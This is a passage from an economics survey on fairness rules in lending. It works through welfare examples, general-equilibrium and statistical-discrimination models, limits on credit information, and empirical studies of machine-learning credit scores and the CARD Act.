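| No tax | 0.630 | 0.660 | 17.3% | 0.416 |
| Simple tax | 0.551 | 0.712 | 15.9% | 0.392 |
| Learned tax | 0.622 | 0.767 | 21.8% | 0.477 |
| Cartel | 1.000 | 0.709 | 39.5% | 0.709 |

The learned tax raised welfare by 15% over the untaxed market, but welfare in this table is profit multiplied by fairness. It leaves out consumer surplus, so a borrower who pays more or drops out counts only through the gap between groups. The cartel scored highest, although more than twice as many people went without loans as in the untaxed market. Under the learned tax, more low-income people borrowed, but fewer middle- and high-income people did, and total borrowing fell. The simple tax scored lowest, but it may well have been the best of the four for borrowers, because it narrowed the gap while total borrowing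 rose.

Thibodeau and colleagues acknowledge that equal access can result from excluding more people, and they suggest measuring the gap in consumer surplus between groups instead. Because this is also a gap, a regulator would still have to look at the level of surplus in each group. Their simulator can calculate surplus from prices and consumers' price sensitivity.

### How modelling choices reverse the result

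A 2023 workshop paper, *Are computational interventions to advance fair lending robust to different modeling choices*, identifies four assumptions that can change whether a policy appears to help borrowers: whether borrowers' interests align with the lender's, whether borrowers all want the same thing, whether lenders can vary loan terms as well as approve or reject applications, and whether lenders or borrowers pay for the policy. The paper considers fairness constraints, the use of new kinds of data, and explanations that tell rejected applicants what they could change. Under different but reasonable assumptions, each policy can go from helping borrowers to harming them.

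The worked example has the same problem. The table shows how demographic parity changes each group's welfare relative to no constraint, under the same assumptions about prices and repayment.

| Assumption about prices | A, default −2 | B, default −2 | A, default −4 | B, default −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender bears the cost, rate fixed at 25% | +7.5 | −7.0 | −7.5 | −5.0 |
| Borrowers pay, one price | +10.5 | −22.5 | −4.5 | −20.5 |
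| Borrowers pay, middle band charged 30% | +2.1 | −14.1 | −12.9 | −12.1 |
| Borrowers pay, one price, higher rates reduce repayment | −3.2 | −27.9 | −21.8 | −27.1 |

If default is valued at −2 and repayment doesn't change, group A gains more when borrowers pay for its new loans than when the lender does, because competition has made the loans cheaper and most of the borrowers who pay belong to B. If lenders can charge the middle band 30%, that band pays for most of its own risk, and A's gain nearly disappears. A's top band loses in all three cases where borrowers pay.

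In the last row, the effect on group A changes sign even though the harm from each default is the same, because a higher rate now causes more defaults among people who already had loans as well as among new borrowers. With default valued at −2, A is better off as long as a ten-point rise in the interest rate lowers the repayment probability by less than about 1.7 points.

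## General-equilibrium models of borrowing, saving and repayment

Lenders get much of the money they lend from savers. When a fairness rule leads them to lend more, they may have to offer a higher deposit rate to attract enough savings, and borrowers then pay more for every loan. A change in who gets approved can also affect how hard people try to qualify. A general-equilibrium model includes both of these responses in addition to those in the previous section.

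No published study seems to impose demographic parity or equal opportunity in a general-equilibrium model of borrowing, saving and repayment and then report welfare for each group. The closest work may be a 2022 study, described in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, of how different fairness constraints affect interest rates and welfare when lenders compete. Some economists have separately studied how parity rules change people's incentives, mostly in job markets. Others have built detailed models of household borrowing to study other policies, such as limits on what credit records may contain.

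### The market for savings

In the worked example with competing lenders, the lenders raised money at no cost, charged everyone one price and could not charge more than 30%. Suppose they now need deposits, and that households deposit 2,000 × i thousand dollars when the deposit rate is i. Each percentage point brings in another $20,000, enough for 20 loans. Write N for the number of loans, r for the loan rate and p̄ for the borrowers' average repayment probability. Two conditions must hold:

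p̄ · (1 + r) = 1 + i, so that lenders break even, and

N = 2,000 · i, so that savings equal loans.

Without a fairness constraint, lenders make 80 loans, all in the top band. The deposit rate is then 80/2,000, or 4%, and the loan rate is 1.04/0.9 − 1, or 15.6%.

Demographic parity requires 50 loans in each group, or 100 in total, with an average repayment probability of 0.855. If lenders could raise the extra $20,000 elsewhere at 4%, perhaps from abroad, the pooled loan rate would be 21.6%. But if they have to raise it from the same savers, the deposit rate must rise to 5%, which raises the loan rate to 22.8%.

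The table shows welfare in units of $250. As before, a repaid loan is worth 2 − 4r to the borrower and a default is worth −2. Savers' welfare is the interest they receive minus the least interest they would have accepted to save that amount. This is the counterpart of consumer surplus.

| | No constraint | Parity, deposit rate stays at 4% | Parity, deposit rate adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 80 | 100 | 100 |
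| Deposit rate | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| Loan rate | 15.6% | 21.6% | 22.8% |
| Welfare of A's borrowers | 20.8 | 26.9 | 25.1 |
| Welfare of B's borrowers | 62.4 | 41.1 | 38.9 |
| Welfare of savers | 6.4 | 6.4 | 10.0 |

The rise in the deposit rate costs borrowers $1,000 in total, all of which goes to savers. About $100 compensates savers for saving more than they otherwise would, and the other $900 is a gain. The higher rate removes almost a third of what group A would have gained from the rule. Group B's borrowers lose too, but if B's members also own the deposits, the group gets 3.6 units back and its total loss falls from 23.5 to about 20. A table of borrowers' welfare alone would leave out this transfer.

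The transfer is large here because these 100 loans make up the whole market for funds. If they were 5% of all borrowing, a 25% increase in their number would raise total borrowing by 1.25%, the deposit rate from 4% to 4.05%, and the pooled loan rate by about 0.06 percentage points. A fixed deposit rate is therefore a reasonable approximation for a rule that covers only credit cards or small personal loans, but it is harder to defend for one that covers all mortgages.

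The effect also grows if higher loan rates cause defaults. Suppose again that a ten-point rise in the loan rate lowers the repayment probability by two points, and that the bands' repayment probabilities at zero interest are 0.9 and 0.75. The unconstrained loan rate is then 21.3%. For the same 100 loans, the pooled rate would be 31.2% with deposits at 4% and 33.1% with deposits at 5%, so the higher deposit rate adds 1.9 points instead of 1.2.

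Both pooled rates are above the 30% cap. If the regulator keeps the cap, a loan to someone in A's middle band paired with a loan to someone in B's top band returns 99 cents per dollar, so lenders won't make that pair of loans. They comply with parity by lending to 20 people in each group, all in the top band. Total lending halves, the deposit rate falls to 2%, and the loan rate falls to 18.1%. Nobody in A gets a new loan, but its existing borrowers gain 2.6 units from the lower rate. Forty people in B lose their loans, B's welfare falls by 25.3, and savers lose 4.8.

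### Whether people still try to qualify

So far each person's repayment probability has depended only on their score band and the loan rate. People can also raise this probability themselves, for instance by paying down debt or training for a steadier job, and whether the effort is worthwhile depends on how lenders will treat them.

Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury studied this problem in a 1993 paper on hiring. In their model, two groups have the same abilities, and employers see only an imperfect signal of whether a worker has made a costly investment in skills. Employers' beliefs about a group can then be self-fulfilling. The argument also applies to lending.

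Suppose people who invest always repay, and people who don't invest always default. Lenders gain 1 on a repaid loan and lose 4 on a default. Half of the people who invest have a clearly good record, and the other half have an unclear one. Among people who don't invest, 20% have an unclear record and 80% have a clearly bad one. The cost of investing is spread evenly across people, from zero to the value of a loan.

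Lenders approve people with unclear records if more than about 62% of their group has invested. If lenders approve only good records, investing raises a person's chance of a loan from 0 to 50%, so half of the group invests. That is below 62%, so lenders are right to reject unclear records. If lenders approve unclear records too, investing raises the chance of a loan from 20% to 100%, so 80% of the group invests and lenders are right to be lenient. Two identical groups, A and B, can therefore keep facing different standards. If lenders are strict with A and lenient with B, they approve 25% of A and 84% of B.

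The effect of demographic parity then depends on the size of the groups. If they are equally large, the cheapest way for lenders to comply is at first to approve 60% of each, by approving A's unclear records and turning down some of B's. The share of A that invests rises to 80%, while B's drops to about 64%. After a few more rounds of adjustment, both groups settle at 80%, and lenders treat them alike without being forced to.

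If A makes up less than about 12% of applicants, lenders would rather approve risky people in A than refuse good customers in B. To match B's 84% approval rate, they have to approve many people in A with clearly bad records. People in A then gain little by investing, because they are likely to get a loan either way. The share of A that invests falls from 50% to 32% and eventually to 20%. At that point lenders approve 84 of every 100 people in A, and 64 of those 84 default. Coate and Loury call this kind of result a patronizing equilibrium. They also give conditions under which a parity rule eliminates the negative stereotype.

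A patronizing equilibrium is probably less of a danger in lending than in hiring. An unqualified worker usually gains from getting a better job, but a borrower who defaults may end up worse off than without the loan. If default would leave them worse off, approving more people who haven't invested makes investing *more* attractive to them, because it helps them avoid default. Coate and Loury's mechanism applies to borrowers who value the loan even if they default on it, such as someone who needs cash for an emergency and has little to lose in bankruptcy.

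Group size matters even when lenders have perfect information. *From Fair Decision Making to Social Equality* (2018) considers an institution that knows exactly who is qualified and must satisfy demographic parity. It either rejects some qualified applicants from the group with the higher share of them or accepts some unqualified applicants from the other group. If the lender gains 1 from accepting a qualified applicant and loses 4 from accepting an unqualified one, it accepts unqualified applicants only when the better-qualified group makes up more than 80% of applicants.

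In the original worked example, 65.5 of A's 100 applicants and 81.5 of B's would repay. If the groups were the same size, a lender with perfect foresight that had to approve both at the same rate would refuse about a fifth of the people in B who would repay. If B made up more than 80% of applicants, the lender would instead approve 46% of the people in A who would default. The incentive to become a reliable borrower therefore weakens in B when the groups are similar in size and in A when A is a small minority.

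In Coate and Loury's model, one group's investment has no effect on the other unless a policy links them. Andrea Moro and Peter Norman's 2004 general-equilibrium model of statistical discrimination, which is discrimination based on beliefs about a group's average, links the groups through wages. Firms need both skilled and unskilled work, and wages depend on how much of each is available. When more members of one group acquire skills, skilled work becomes less scarce and the other group has less reason to acquire them. Identical groups can end up unequal even in an economy where a single group would have only one equilibrium, and the dominant group can gain from the discrimination.

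The market for savings links borrowers in a similar way. Suppose everyone in A's middle band moves up to the top band. With no fairness constraint, lenders now make 110 loans, the deposit rate rises to 5.5% and the loan rate rises from 15.6% to 17.2%. Each of B's 60 borrowers pays about $17 more on a $1,000 loan. Nobody in B loses a loan, but the higher rate gives B's borrowers a reason to oppose policies that help A qualify. Savers gain, as they did under parity.

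In a 2020 paper, Lydia Liu and several co-authors model a group whose members invest according to what the group can expect to gain, and an institution that keeps updating its decision rule in its own interest. They compare two remedies. Using a separate decision rule for each group leads to the best outcome if the rules can identify qualified people perfectly. If they can't, the effects differ between groups and can depend on where each group starts. Subsidising investment leads to better equilibria for the disadvantaged group even when the rules make mistakes.

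In the lending version of Coate and Loury's model, a temporary subsidy can have a lasting effect. If a regulator pays 15% of a loan's value to each person in group A who invests, the share that invests rises from 50% to 65%. That exceeds the 62% lenders need to approve unclear records, so they start doing so, and this raises the share to 95%. If the regulator then withdraws the subsidy, 80% still invest. Unlike parity, this works however small group A is. But someone has to pay for the subsidy, and the regulator has to be able to tell who has invested.

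*How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (2020) simulates lending under parity rules, using credit scores for Black and white Americans and letting repayment behaviour change. In these simulations, raising the chance that an unreliable borrower became reliable after getting a loan always raised both groups' repayment rates. Demographic parity generally left those rates closer together than equal opportunity did. The paper also shows that there may be no stable outcome to compare. In a separate test on criminal-justice data, the qualification rate swung up and down indefinitely under some assumptions.

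### Limits on what lenders may know

Economists usually calibrate models of household credit to match facts such as bankruptcy rates and total debt, then change one policy and compare the results. None of the calibrated models below requires lenders to equalize approval rates or error rates. Several study what happens when the law or technology prevents lenders from using certain information, which resembles fairness through unawareness. However, that information usually concerns past debts or hidden risk, and the models compare patient and impatient people, or high and low earners, rather than racial groups or men and women.

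Chatterjee, Corbae and colleagues treat a credit score as a reputation in *A Quantitative Theory of the Credit Score* (2020, published in *Econometrica* in 2023). In their model, some people are more patient than others, meaning that they care more about the future. Lenders can't observe patience directly, so they infer it from how people borrow and repay. Their earlier draft, *A Theory of Credit Scoring and the Competitive Pricing of Default Risk* (2016), assumes that borrowers have a legal right to default, new lenders can enter freely, and lenders can't agree to punish defaulters. Any penalty for default then comes only from what it reveals about the borrower.

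For example, suppose half of borrowers are patient and default 2% of the time, and half are impatient and default 10% of the time. A lender that knows nothing about a borrower expects a 6% chance of default and, with deposits at 4%, charges 10.6% interest. If the borrower repays, the chance that they are patient rises from 50% to 52%, and the rate on their next loan is 10.4%. If they default, that chance falls to 17%, and the rate is 13.9%.

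If the law barred lenders from tracking past behaviour, everyone would pay 10.6% interest, which is 3.2 percentage points less than past defaulters paid with tracking. But default would no longer damage a borrower's reputation. If both types then defaulted three percentage points more often, everyone would pay 14.3%, more than past defaulters paid with tracking.

Chatterjee and colleagues estimated their model using credit-market data and changes in people's credit scores over time. They found two types of people, nearly equal in number, whose patience differs by 3%. In their estimated economy, banning tracking causes a net loss because the harm from higher interest rates exceeds the benefit of bankruptcy forgiveness.

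A ban on using race or sex would not have this effect. People can't change their race by repaying a loan, so if lenders ignore race, borrowers have as much reason to protect their credit record as before. The result is therefore evidence only about the broad form of unawareness, and only if that form also removes payment history, not about parity rules.

Chatterjee, Corbae and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Scores and Inequality across the Life Cycle*, extend the theory to explain why credit scores rise and spread out as people age, and use it to study legal restrictions on information about events such as medical expenses. Albanesi (2025), in a discussion with the same title, reports their finding that removing medical debt from credit reports lowers welfare because lenders become worse at telling types of borrowers apart.

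Albanesi doubts this result. The model assumes that credit scores are unbiased and informative signals of default risk, and she argues that real scores fall well short of that. She and Domonkos Vamossy used a machine-learning model that ranks borrowers by risk more accurately than standard scores do, and it placed 47% of borrowers with subprime scores in a different risk category. Subprime borrowers overall defaulted 44% of the time, but those the model reclassified as near prime defaulted only 17% of the time. Among people in the lowest fifth of incomes who did not default, the model raised their risk ranking by about six percentiles.

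Medical collections, which are unpaid medical bills that a provider has passed to a debt collector, seem to add little to a credit score's accuracy. Albanesi cites a test by VantageScore, a credit-scoring company, in which removing them had a negligible effect. A US consumer regulator found that credit reports often record them wrongly. Deleting an item that doesn't predict default can't make lenders much worse at judging risk, so the welfare loss in the model should largely disappear. The welfare loss from unawareness therefore depends on how well each piece of information predicts default, which economists have to measure item by item.

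She also gives an example of how weak a ban on one variable can be. US credit scores may not use age, but they may use the length of a person's credit history, and average scores still rise by more than 40 points between the ages of 26 and 41.

Athreya, Tam and Young, in *A Quantitative Theory of Information and Unsecured Credit*, approach the same question from the other direction. They ask how much of the growth in US consumer borrowing since the 1980s came from lenders learning more about their customers. Households in the model earn uncertain incomes over a lifetime and may declare bankruptcy. A household sells a promise to pay $1 next period for a price q, and competition sets

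q = (1 − π̂) · ψ / (1 + r + φ),

where π̂ is the lender's estimate of the chance of default, ψ is the chance that the borrower survives, r is the interest rate on savings and φ is the cost of making the loan. With r at 4%, a 10% chance of default and the other two factors set aside, q is 0.865. The household gets $865 for a promise to pay $1,000, which is an interest rate of 15.6%, the same as the top band pays in the market for savings above.

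In one version of the model, lenders see everything that helps them predict default. In the other, they can't see a household's lasting income prospects, how much it would suffer from bankruptcy apart from the financial cost, or both. They have to guess these from other information, including the size of the loan the household asks for.

Better information accounted for about 46% of the rise in bankruptcies between the two periods, 77% of the increased spread in interest rates and 73% of the increased discount for good borrowers. It would have raised total debt by about one and a half times the actual increase. The comparison implies that a rule hiding this information would reduce borrowing and bankruptcy and make interest rates more equal. The welfare loss would be small, because Athreya and colleagues find only small gains from better information. They measure those gains ex ante, before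 a household knows how its life will turn out, so a small average could hide larger gains and losses for particular households.

Hiding information also doesn't necessarily lead to one price for everyone. Athreya and colleagues judge full pooling to be unlikely because safer households in their model can ask for smaller loans to show that they are safe and get a lower rate. The lack of information then hurts safer borrowers partly by leading them to borrow less than they would like, which a comparison of interest rates alone wouldn't show. The model takes the interest rate on savings as given, so it can't produce a gain for savers like the one in the worked example.

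Corbae and Glover (2023), in *Employer Credit Checks*, study a ban on information in the labor market. Many US employers check applicants' credit reports, and by 2018 eleven states had limited or banned the practice. Legislators worried that people who lost a job and fell behind on their debts would then be unable to find work because of their credit records. In the model, patient workers are more likely to repay and are also more productive, because they invest more in their skills. A good credit record therefore helps employers identify productive workers, and the model also produces the trap that worried legislators.

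A ban on employer credit checks removes the trap but makes hiring less efficient, because workers of high and low productivity now apply for the same jobs. Average job-finding rates fall by 1.3% for highly productive workers and rise by 1.7% for less productive ones. Workers also have less reason to repay their debts, since employers no longer see whether they did. Lenders respond by raising interest rates and lending less, and this response on its own lowers everyone's welfare.

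The US data that Corbae and Glover use give some support for both effects. After a ban, job openings in the affected occupations fell by 5.5% compared with exempt ones, and people whose credit scores were one standard deviation above average became 1.1 percentage points more likely to fall behind on a debt. This fits the model's prediction that patient people, who gain most from a good record, respond most when that record matters less.

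Estimating the effects on protected groups requires further assumptions. If 40% of group A and 60% of group B are highly productive, and everyone starts with the same job-finding rate, the model's figures imply a 0.5% rise in job-finding for A and a 0.1% fall for B. But Corbae and Glover cite research by Alexander Bartik and Scott Nelson, who found that the bans significantly reduced job-finding rates for Black applicants.

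One possible reason is that employers who can't see credit records rely more on what they believe about a group's average, as in Coate and Loury's theory. Weighting each type's results by its share of the group leaves out this effect, because it assumes that employers treat people of the same type alike whatever their group. The same caution applies to lenders who lose access to part of a credit record.

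### Competition and interest caps

Models of competition between lenders show who gains when credit becomes cheaper and easier to get, although competition is not itself a fairness constraint. Herkenhoff and Raveendranathan (2024), in *Who Bears the Welfare Costs of Monopoly?*, study the US credit card industry of the 1970s and 1980s, when court cases broke up regional monopolies. The early cards pooled borrowers almost completely. For its first card programme, in Fresno in 1958, Bank of America planned to charge every customer 1.5% a month on unpaid balances and to offer a credit limit of either $300 or $500.

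Herkenhoff and Raveendranathan measure welfare by the one-time payment that would make a household under monopoly as well off as it would be with more competition. Payments in dollars are easier to add up across households than percentages of lifetime consumption, and the measure allows for households changing their plans after receiving the money. They compare a single lender with 20 lenders that collude on interest rates but compete by offering higher credit limits.

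The change is worth $3,600 to the lowest tenth of earners, or about half their annual income, and $1,200 to the highest tenth. To a newborn with no assets, it is worth 0.73% of lifetime consumption. Most of the gain comes from a 90% rise in credit limits, which helps poor households keep up their spending when their income falls. With perfect competition, interest rates halve, credit limits double and the gain for the lowest tenth rises to nearly $5,000.

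Market power also affects who would pay for a fairness rule. Between 1975 and 1982, unexpected falls in market interest rates had no effect on the lowest credit card rates that banks offered, although rates on similar consumer loans followed the market closely. The zero-profit calculation in the market for savings, where borrowers pay the whole cost of more expensive deposits, therefore looks like a poor description of credit cards in that period. A card issuer might have absorbed part of the cost of a fairness rule. But this evidence is about falls in lenders' costs, and lenders might pass on increases more readily.

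The 2019 version, also titled *Who Bears the Welfare Costs of Monopoly?*, has a savings rate that adjusts in general equilibrium. Moving from one lender to two leaves 93–96% of people at least as well off. Poor households gain from borrowing more at lower rates, while the richest gain because greater demand for credit raises the interest on their savings. Savers gain for the same reason in the worked example, which suggests that their gain there doesn't depend only on the numbers chosen. But in that example people who were already borrowing lose, whereas more competition lets both savers and borrowers gain because the monopolist loses.

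How much poor households gain also depends on whether lenders can set different terms for them. When Herkenhoff and Raveendranathan let lenders offer high and low earners different terms and increase the number of lenders from two to nine, high earners gain the equivalent of 4.9% of GDP per person and low earners only 0.3%. Low earners default more often, so lenders keep their credit limits tight however many competitors there are.

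They also test a uniform cap on the spread, the gap between what lenders charge and what their money costs them. This is closer to a fairness rule because it limits how much more lenders can charge risky borrowers than safe ones, though it doesn't require them to approve anyone. The best cap achieves at most a third of the gain from competitive pricing, and it leaves low earners worse off. No single cap makes both high and low earners better off, and a very tight one hurts low earners most because lenders cut their credit limits.

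The effect of a cap is less clear in the worked example. With deposits at 4%, the 30% cap stops lenders from offering the middle band a loan at 38.7%, the rate without pooling. But if a default is worth −2, these borrowers lose on average from any loan above 33.3%, so on average the cap does not harm them.

In the calibrated models, households understand their own risks and can use bankruptcy as a kind of insurance. This is why reforms that increase competition among lenders raise both bankruptcies and welfare in Herkenhoff and Raveendranathan's model. Liu and colleagues' credit-score simulations treat every default as a loss for the borrower, so the two kinds of model could give different welfare results for the same parity rule.

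## Equilibrium models estimated on loan data

Unlike the calibrated models in the previous section, the studies in this section use records of individual loans, often millions of them, to estimate how borrowers and lenders behave. Researchers add an equilibrium condition, usually that competition leaves lenders with no profit. They then change the rules or the lenders' information in the model and solve it again to get what economists call a counterfactual.

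These counterfactuals give lenders better predictions, make credit scores more accurate for some groups, stop card companies from raising rates, or shorten credit histories. None imposes a parity rule, so their implications for demographic parity or equal opportunity have to be inferred. But the models used here estimate quantities that the models in earlier sections assumed, such as how much lenders charge above cost and how often marginal borrowers default.

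### Better default prediction in the mortgage market

Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, asked how borrowers of different races would fare if mortgage lenders switched to machine learning. They used 9.4 million US mortgages from 2009 to 2013 and counted borrowers as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind within three years. They compared an older method, the logit, with a newer one, the random forest. A logit turns a weighted sum of a borrower's characteristics into a probability of default. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees and can pick up more complicated patterns. The random forest explained 14.3% more of the variation in defaults than the logit.

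Goldsmith-Pinkham (2021), in *Economics, Discrimination and Inequality*, explains why such an improvement helps some people and hurts others. The new predictions have the same average as the old ones but are more spread out. Suppose equal numbers of people have low, medium and high debts, and their true chances of default are 2%, 4% and 10%. A method that can only fit a straight line predicts 1.3%, 5.3% and 9.3%. A flexible method gets all three right, so people with medium debts look safer than before and everyone else looks riskier.

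Suppose that everyone in one group has medium debts and the other group is split evenly between low and high debts. The straight line gives both groups an average risk of 5.3%. The flexible method gives them 4% and 6%, although neither method uses group membership.

In the mortgage data, about 65% of white non-Hispanic and Asian borrowers looked safer under the random forest, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers. Fuster and colleagues attribute most of the unequal effect to the model's flexibility, and much less to its ability to infer race from other data. Fairness through unawareness would therefore do little to prevent the unequal effect.

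To turn predictions into loans, they assume that competing lenders charge each borrower the rate at which the lender just breaks even:

(1 − P)·(1 + R)·L + P·K = (1 + ρ)·L.

Here P is the chance of default, R the interest rate, L the loan, ρ the lender's cost of funds and K what the lender recovers after a default. K is the smaller of the debt and 75% of the home's value, minus 10% of the loan for expenses. On a $200,000 loan for a $250,000 home, the lender recovers $167,500 if the borrower defaults. If funds cost 4%, it charges 6.25% to someone with a 10% chance of default. As in Stiglitz and Weiss's theory, some applicants can't get a loan at any rate, because P rises with R.

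Better prediction can raise approvals and spread out interest rates at the same time. Suppose lenders can't break even on anyone with more than a 15% chance of default. The older method estimates a 16% chance for 100 similar applicants, so lenders refuse them all. If the random forest estimates a 10% chance for half of them and 22% for the other half, the first half get loans. Among borrowers the older method put at 10%, the random forest may put half at 6% and half at 14%. They all still get loans, but half now pay 5.3% interest and the rest pay 7.3%.

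Approvals can also fall when a better method reveals that some approved borrowers are too risky, but in the estimated market they rose in every group. The table gives Goldsmith-Pinkham's figures, with the older method first. Rates are in percentage points relative to the market average, and the last column gives the standard deviation of rates within each group.

| Group | Approved | Average rate relative to market | Spread of rates within group |
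|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 77.7% → 79.3% | +0.022 → +0.060 | 0.365 → 0.461 |
| White Hispanic | 85.6% → 86.4% | −0.031 → −0.008 | 0.333 → 0.414 |
| White non-Hispanic | 90.3% → 91.1% | −0.083 → −0.090 | 0.296 → 0.356 |
| Asian | 92.4% → 93.3% | −0.108 → −0.123 | 0.274 → 0.322 |

The approval gap between Black and white non-Hispanic borrowers narrowed from 12.6 to 11.8 points, but the gap in average rates widened from 0.105 to 0.150 points, which a regulator who tracked only demographic parity would miss.

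These changes are small in dollars. The rise in Black borrowers' average rate comes to $76 a year on a $200,000 loan. Part of the rise may come from adding newly approved borrowers, who probably pay more than most, to the average, rather than from anyone's rate going up. If they pay one percentage point above the market, they account for about half of the rise. The wider spread of rates within groups affects more people, because many safe borrowers pay less and many risky ones pay more.

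The data include only mortgages that lenders made, in years when credit was tight. The approval rates in the table therefore describe people whom some lender had accepted, and the effect on people whom lenders turned away could be quite different.

### When scores are less accurate for some groups

Machine learning is limited by the data lenders have, which may be less informative about some people than others. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) linked 50 million Americans' credit reports from 2009 to 2017 to property records and to names and addresses, which they used to infer who belonged to a racial or ethnic minority. They then tested how well a widely used credit score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted default after a mortgage application. For unsuccessful applicants, they checked for defaults on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans.

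Accuracy here is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen person who repays above a randomly chosen person who defaults. Random ranking would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1. The score's accuracy was 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants. It was 0.787 for applicants in the bottom quarter by income and 0.868 for everyone else.

A lender that knows a score is noisy gives it less weight. In Blattner and Nelson's model, the score s equals the applicant's true creditworthiness plus random noise. If the score were the lender's only information, its best estimate would be

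x = (h₁·s + h₀·μ) / (h₁ + h₀),

where μ is the average creditworthiness of the applicant's group, h₁ is the precision of the score (one divided by the variance of the noise), and h₀ measures how closely the group's members cluster around the average. As the noise grows, h₁ shrinks and the estimate moves towards the group average. A very good applicant from a group with noisy scores and a low average then looks mediocre. The full model adds a second signal that stands for everything else the lender knows.

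To estimate the noise, Blattner and Nelson needed to know how risky the applicants whom banks narrowly refused were. They used the timing of examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law that encourages banks to lend in lower-income areas. Banks lend more just before an exam, so the extra borrowers are people they would otherwise have narrowly refused. If lenders had no useful information, these borrowers would default about as often as the average borrower. The better the information, the larger the difference in default rates. Together with data on scores and approvals, the estimated difference implied that the standard deviation of the noise was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others.

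In the counterfactual, scores are as precise for minority applicants as for non-minority applicants, and as precise for low-income applicants as for higher-income ones. Lenders lose 40% of the loan on each default and adjust their approval thresholds until they break even. Everything else, including each group's true risk, stays the same. The table compares the results with a benchmark in which lenders know each person's exact chance of default.

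| | Minority, actual scores | Minority, equal precision | Low-income, actual scores | Low-income, equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 37.4% | 45.4% | 35.7% | 36.5% |
| Approval gap with the other group | 17.1 points | 9.1 points | 17.8 points | 17.0 points |
| Rate of mistaken refusals | 9.7% | 6.0% | 6.2% | 8.6% |
| Rate of mistaken approvals | 14.1% | 5.1% | 9.9% | 5.5% |

Blattner and Nelson summarise this as roughly halving the disparities in approvals and misallocated credit. That holds for minority applicants, but the approval gap for low-income applicants barely moves. Better scores help low-income applicants mainly by preventing loans that lenders shouldn't have made, but mistaken refusals become more common. The estimates for this group are less certain, because the effect of exams on lending to them is less clear.

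A second counterfactual removes all information about applicants except the credit score. The rate of mistaken refusals then rises from 9.7% to 14.0% for minority applicants and from 6.2% to 12.6% for low-income applicants. The broad form of unawareness may therefore hurt good applicants by removing the information that lets them make up for a poor score.

### Why better scores differ from a parity rule

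A parity rule makes the lender approve more people without giving it better information about them. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants have a 0.9 chance of repaying and the other 50 have a 0.6 chance. The lender has the same payoffs as in the worked example, so it needs an average repayment probability of at least 0.8. Its score labels each applicant a good or poor risk. If the score labels only 64% of people correctly, those labeled good risks repay 79.2% of the time, and the lender refuses everyone. If it labels 90% correctly, those labeled good risks repay 87% of the time, and the lender approves all 50 of them.

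| | Good risks approved | Poor risks approved | Lender's profit | Borrowers' welfare, default −2 | Borrowers' welfare, default −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy score, no rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy score, lender must approve 50 | 32 | 18 | −2 | 18.8 | −2 |
| Accurate score, no rule | 45 | 5 | 17.5 | 30.5 | 17.5 |

The approval rate is 50% in both of the last two rows. Under the parity rule, the lender approves 18 people who are likely to struggle, and the group ends up worse off if default is harmful enough. With the accurate score, the group gains either way and the lender makes money, so it would lend without a rule.

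The accurate score is hard to produce. Blattner and Nelson tested whether the scoring formula caused the accuracy gap between minority and non-minority applicants, for instance because the law forbids it to use race. They trained separate machine-learning models for the two groups, and the gap stayed almost the same, at 0.048 compared with 0.047 for a single model. About half of the gap came from the contents of applicants' credit files. Minority and low-income applicants more often had short records, few accounts or past defaults, which make repayment harder to predict. Adding data on payday loans didn't help. Blattner and Nelson suspect that much of the remaining gap reflects less stable incomes, which better credit files couldn't fix.

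This creates a trap similar to the one in Bouyamourn and Tolbert's theory, since people need credit to build the records that would get them credit. Better scores and a parity rule may therefore be less separate than the example suggests, because a rule that brought people into the market would also lengthen their records. The lender might later approve many of them without being required to. The counterfactual can't show this effect because it changes the scores' precision directly, without modelling how the records improved.

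### A study that points the other way

Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, disagree that improving the algorithm does little for disadvantaged borrowers. Their machine-learning model, mentioned in the previous section, uses Experian credit reports for a million US households from 2004 to 2015, and only information that scoring companies may legally use. Its accuracy, on the same scale as above, was about 0.91, compared with 0.85 for a conventional score. The conventional score put 41% of consumers in the wrong risk category.

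The improvement was largest for young, low-income and minority borrowers, because the model performed better for people with short credit files, few types of credit or past defaults. Young and low-income borrowers moved up the ranking, as did minority borrowers in most cases. One likely reason is that a short history or an application for new credit lowers a conventional score. Length of credit history explained 15% of the variation in the conventional score but only 8% in the new model's score, while the amount owed explained 30% and 49% respectively.

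The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Blattner and Nelson argued in an earlier draft that better prediction can't cure "data bias", their term for thin or uninformative files. But compared with the conventional score, their best model raised accuracy from 0.829 to 0.887 for non-minority applicants and from 0.774 to 0.840 for minority applicants, which narrowed the gap from 0.055 to 0.047. Both studies therefore find that better algorithms help disadvantaged groups, but they differ on how much of the gap remains.

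Albanesi and Vamossy's results are harder to reconcile with those of Fuster and colleagues. Albanesi and Vamossy replace a commercial score, while Fuster and colleagues compare two methods that both use a commercial score and details of the mortgage, so the second method has less to correct. Albanesi and Vamossy also study everyone with a credit report, while Fuster and colleagues study only people who got mortgages. Finally, Albanesi and Vamossy have no data on individuals' race, so they must rely on where people live.

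The study's result is also about rankings. Someone can move up only if someone else moves down, and a higher rank doesn't guarantee a loan or a lower rate. Without a model of how lenders would respond, the study can't measure how much better off anyone would be.

### Limits on raising credit card rates

The Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure (CARD) Act of 2009 restricted how card companies could use what they learned about customers after opening their accounts. Companies had often raised a customer's rate when the customer's credit score fell or their behaviour suggested they would accept a higher one. Nelson (2025), *Private Information and Price Regulation in the US Credit Card Market*, studied the Act's effects using monthly records from issuers that held about 90% of US card balances and a large sample of credit reports.

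Before the Act, around half of borrowing accounts had such an increase at least once a year, and afterwards almost none did. Among people who had similar scores when they opened their accounts, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentile rates fell from about 7.5 percentage points to 5. Companies had to charge safer and riskier customers more similar prices, a form of pooling.

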